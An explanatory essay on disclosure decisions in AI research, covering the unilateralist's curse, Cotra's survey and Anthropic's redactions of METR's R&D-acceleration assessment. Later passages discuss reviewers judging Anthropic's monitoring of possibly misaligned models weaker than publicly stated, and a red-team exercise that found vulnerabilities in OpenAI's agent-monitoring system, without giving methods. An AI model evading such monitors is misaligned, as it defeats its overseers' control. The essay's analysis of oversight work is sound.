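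Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments, although he thought sharing measurements was probably still good overall. He expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding them for success at long tasks in complicated environments, and he thought this would make the agents hard to audit or align. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and that the agents would keep using readable reasoning and the same tools as people.

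Habryka was largely right about the training. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment, observes the result and earns rewards, and contrasts it with imitating recorded examples. Two surveys, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), describe a shift from imitation to this kind of learning, including end-to-end training. *ToolVerse* (2026) automates building practice environments for long tasks. But *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that realistic goals often lack a reward that a program can check, and that environments are expensive to build and maintain.

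Christiano's prediction about readable steps has partly held up. The agent in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) alternates written thoughts with calls to tools, and its reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A person can read the thoughts, but the reward does not train the agent to report its reasons accurately. The safety advantage is therefore weaker than Christiano hoped, at least in published research, though leading companies may train their agents differently.

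The dispute applies more to methods than to measurements. Someone who thinks agents are dangerous may still want the public to know what these agents can do, but has a strong reason not to publish a better way to train them.

### When one optimist is enough

Even if most researchers who know of a dangerous finding would keep it quiet, one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse is that when each of many people can take an action alone, it happens even if only the most optimistic of them favours it.

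Suppose 20 researchers know a result that would do more harm than good in public, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one publishes, even though nobody is selfish. The chance is lower if the researchers all rely on the same argument, because they will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always made the same decision, it would be only 5%.

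Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position pool their information, demand a stronger case before acting alone, or hold a majority vote. If their errors are independent, a vote would almost never approve the harmful publication, because 11 of the 20 would have to be wrong. But consulting everyone may itself spread the dangerous information. Giving everyone a veto doesn't solve the problem either, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If each of 20 reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a useful paper, 64% of useful papers will be blocked.

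Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour the unilateralists, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses the concession to argue against the principle of conformity. The historical average is a poor guide to publishing a dangerous AI method, since nobody can take back a publication that turns out badly.

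### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety research, planned to pay researchers for better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed that. To check for the curse before acting, she asked 47 relatively senior people, who had all worked full time for years on reducing existential risk from AI, whether the plan was good or bad on balance.

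Thirty of the 47 people asked replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Even if the other 17 had all opposed the plan, its supporters would still have been a narrow majority. But many were uneasy, and 11 described their first instinct as torn. Habryka leaned positive, but said he would object if the money paid for something like a $5 million training run on game environments. That would be closer to developing a method than to taking a measurement.

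The survey is good evidence that some of these specialists shared Cotra's optimism, but weaker evidence that the plan was wise. She chose whom to ask, and her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the project. The answers were not anonymous, and she had influence over funding in the respondents' field. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and his centre's evaluation team could not apply for the money. One commenter argued that an independent party should have run the survey. It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone a decision affects, which for AI would mean far more people than specialists in its risks.

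Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, was one of the four with no idea. He worried less about acceleration than about whether the measurements would help. He thought tests might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security, and that even an accurate warning might achieve little because nobody had a workable plan for responding to it. He would have preferred the effort to go into hard limits on AI capabilities. If he is right, Christiano's estimate of the benefits is much too high, even if acceleration does little harm.

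## How do AI developers and safety researchers decide what to disclose?

An organization that makes a risky finding about AI usually decides for itself how much to publish. Some organizations have written rules for these decisions, but outsiders seldom see them applied. In a partial exception in November 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators study how fast its research was going, then redacted most of the evaluators' best evidence.

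### Responses other than secrecy

Bostrom lists several responses to an information hazard, starting with doing nothing. He thinks this is often best, because ignorance has dangers too, and people may invest too little in knowledge even after allowing for the harm it can do. Another response is to seek less information. A laboratory that fears where a training method will lead can stop developing it, which leaves less to leak. If the danger comes from partial information, publishing more may help. For example, a startling demonstration misleads people less if the failed attempts appear beside it. Sometimes presenting the information in a different format or context is enough. Bans, censorship and secrecy are further options.

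Bostrom is wary of restriction partly because it has often served special interests. He quotes an essay by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that secrets bring status and power to the people with access to them, so these people unsurprisingly consider publication dangerous. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken fragile norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting. A company probably weakens those norms less by marking redactions in its public report than by wording the report to hide what was left out.

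### Written policies

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted nondisclosure by default. New results stayed inside the institute unless its staff explicitly decided to release them. This default guards against the unilateralist's curse within an organization, since an enthusiastic researcher can't publish alone, but it also cuts researchers off from outside criticism. The institute later gave up much of this research and turned mainly to policy and public communication, so its rule now matters mostly as a precedent.

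Conjecture, a London AI company, published a policy in 2022 that classed its projects as secret, private or public, with some kept secret even from colleagues. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It gave much the same reason for redactions in 2026.

All three organizations wrote their own rules and judged their own cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a common code that laboratories, funders and publishers could apply to safety research. It includes a four-level disclosure ladder, meant to reconcile openness with information hazards and commercial confidentiality, and a procedure for ruling on disputed hazards. The code is meant to let other people inspect and contest the evidence for a safety claim, not to certify any AI system as safe.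 Navaie recognizes that whoever adopts such a code first may be at a disadvantage, and treats this as a coordination problem.

Navaie also checked ten published papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, and only one met the study's standard for transparency. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with such outside checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone. Even so, the results show that publishing a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone will verify it.

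### The Anthropic redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

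Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

METR was able to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But it also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

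Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Withholding the bottlenecks is the easiest to defend, because a rival that learned which obstacles Anthropic expected to meet next would know where to put its own researchers, even without learning how to overcome them. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, which is a familiar difficulty with idea hazards.

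The remaining public evidence is much less precise than the conclusion. It comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Varying the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the rate of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

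In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could print. He notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. He may be right about the stronger case, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might not agree with METR's interpretation.

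### The general idea without the estimates

A month later, Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and Kaplan remarked that companies rarely share such data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released figures showing how his company's loss had changed over time. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on AI that they would not cross until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

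Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come more from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, than from greater computing power. Anthropic released this general idea even though it had earlier withheld data on the subject, namely the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw. The idea may encourage rivals to spend more on finding better methods, but it doesn't identify one.

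A loss curve also doesn't show anyone how to train a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not their levels. Comparisons of loss with capability scores are more suggestive. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These figures indicate that much of the improvement came after pretraining, in reinforcement learning. This hint would have been valuable a few years earlier, but by December 2026 developers everywhere were using reinforcement learning.

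The exchange also shows that disclosure has a use besides warning the public, because rival companies cannot agree on a limit if none of them knows how the others compare. Published figures are not enough to enforce a limit, though. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that developers can shift their loss by changing how they set up training or format the test, so somebody would still have to check the figures.

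### When the private version is less reassuring

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but still short of a doubling in speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

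The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out doubt that mattered for a safety decision. It is difficult to see how disclosing that doubt would have helped a rival train a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

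An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), found a similar difference on another subject. It relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

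A company may have good reason to withhold examples of what its monitors miss, because the examples may help someone evade them. It can still state plainly how well the monitoring works. Withholding the examples is then a precaution against misuse, whereas a public account that makes the monitoring look better than it is would be the sort of exception to a norm that Bostrom's norm hazard concerns.

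### Commercial secrets and dangerous ones

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the METR redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report because the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

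White's two reasons correspond to different hazards in Bostrom's typology. Losing a commercial secret is an intellectual property hazard, which harms Anthropic. Faster progress everywhere is a development hazard, which threatens everyone if the resulting systems are unsafe. Anthropic has publicly called for companies to slow the pace of AI development, so helping its rivals move faster would be inconsistent. But a company that cared only about its lead would redact much the same pages, so the redactions are poor evidence of Anthropic's motive.

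Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not rule out giving it confidentially to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on the narrow question of confidential access. A committee that keeps the report to itself doesn't compete with Anthropic or speed up its competitors. The main objection is that the report might leak, and each extra copy does add some risk. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of a leak is a reason to insist on secure handling, perhaps by letting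 members read the report without keeping a copy, but it is a weak reason to refuse access altogether.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from public information. Current publications often lack the detail that another company would need to copy a safety measure. Publishing more would also let scientists outside the industry take part, and they have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do.

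One objection to transparency is that it speeds up rivals, since if companies learn from public documents, they will learn about training as well as safety. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is strongest for bottlenecks and training measures, and much weaker for the reliability of a monitoring system or the uncertainty in an estimate that Anthropic had already published. Christiano's case for sharing measurements supports the same distinction, since the most aggressive developers should have the least to learn from them.

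Cotra concedes that redactions to protect intellectual property will limit how much evaluators can publish. METR described the methods it used in its own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, but left out its prompts and code. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the Anthropic report but accepts them in exchange for having it at all. He also wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version, which would give public officials the evidence without giving it to every competitor.

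### What outside reviewers can fix

Outside reviewers can correct a company's account of its own evidence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that basis alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report.

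Reviewers can also assess the redactions. In March, METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by a Claude model, and its review covered what Anthropic had removed for the public version. This is a useful check on whether a redaction hides bad news, but not every review includes it. In the May case, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report, although the report relied substantially on that evidence.

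Some vulnerabilities in AI systems are best fixed before anyone describes them in public because, as with other software flaws, the details are most dangerous before the repair. Two employees of the AI-safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, one from each, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. Confidential access is more useful in this case than immediate publication.

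However much a reviewer sees, readers still have to trust the reviewer. Cotra, an evaluator herself, points out that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from an overly friendly one. Readers have more reason to worry when the company sets the terms of access. The October reviewers worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

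The company also controls what reviewers can examine. Partway through the November assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how the company allocates its computing power, but they are its own figures. METR had unusually wide access, but it worked from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

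A single reviewer may also misread ambiguous evidence, and the METR team was not unanimous about the speed-up. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If they worked independently and published their disagreements, readers could learn how much the conclusion depended on one group's judgment, even if the underlying evidence stayed secret. This would work better if Anthropic could not choose all the evaluators or end a check that was going badly.
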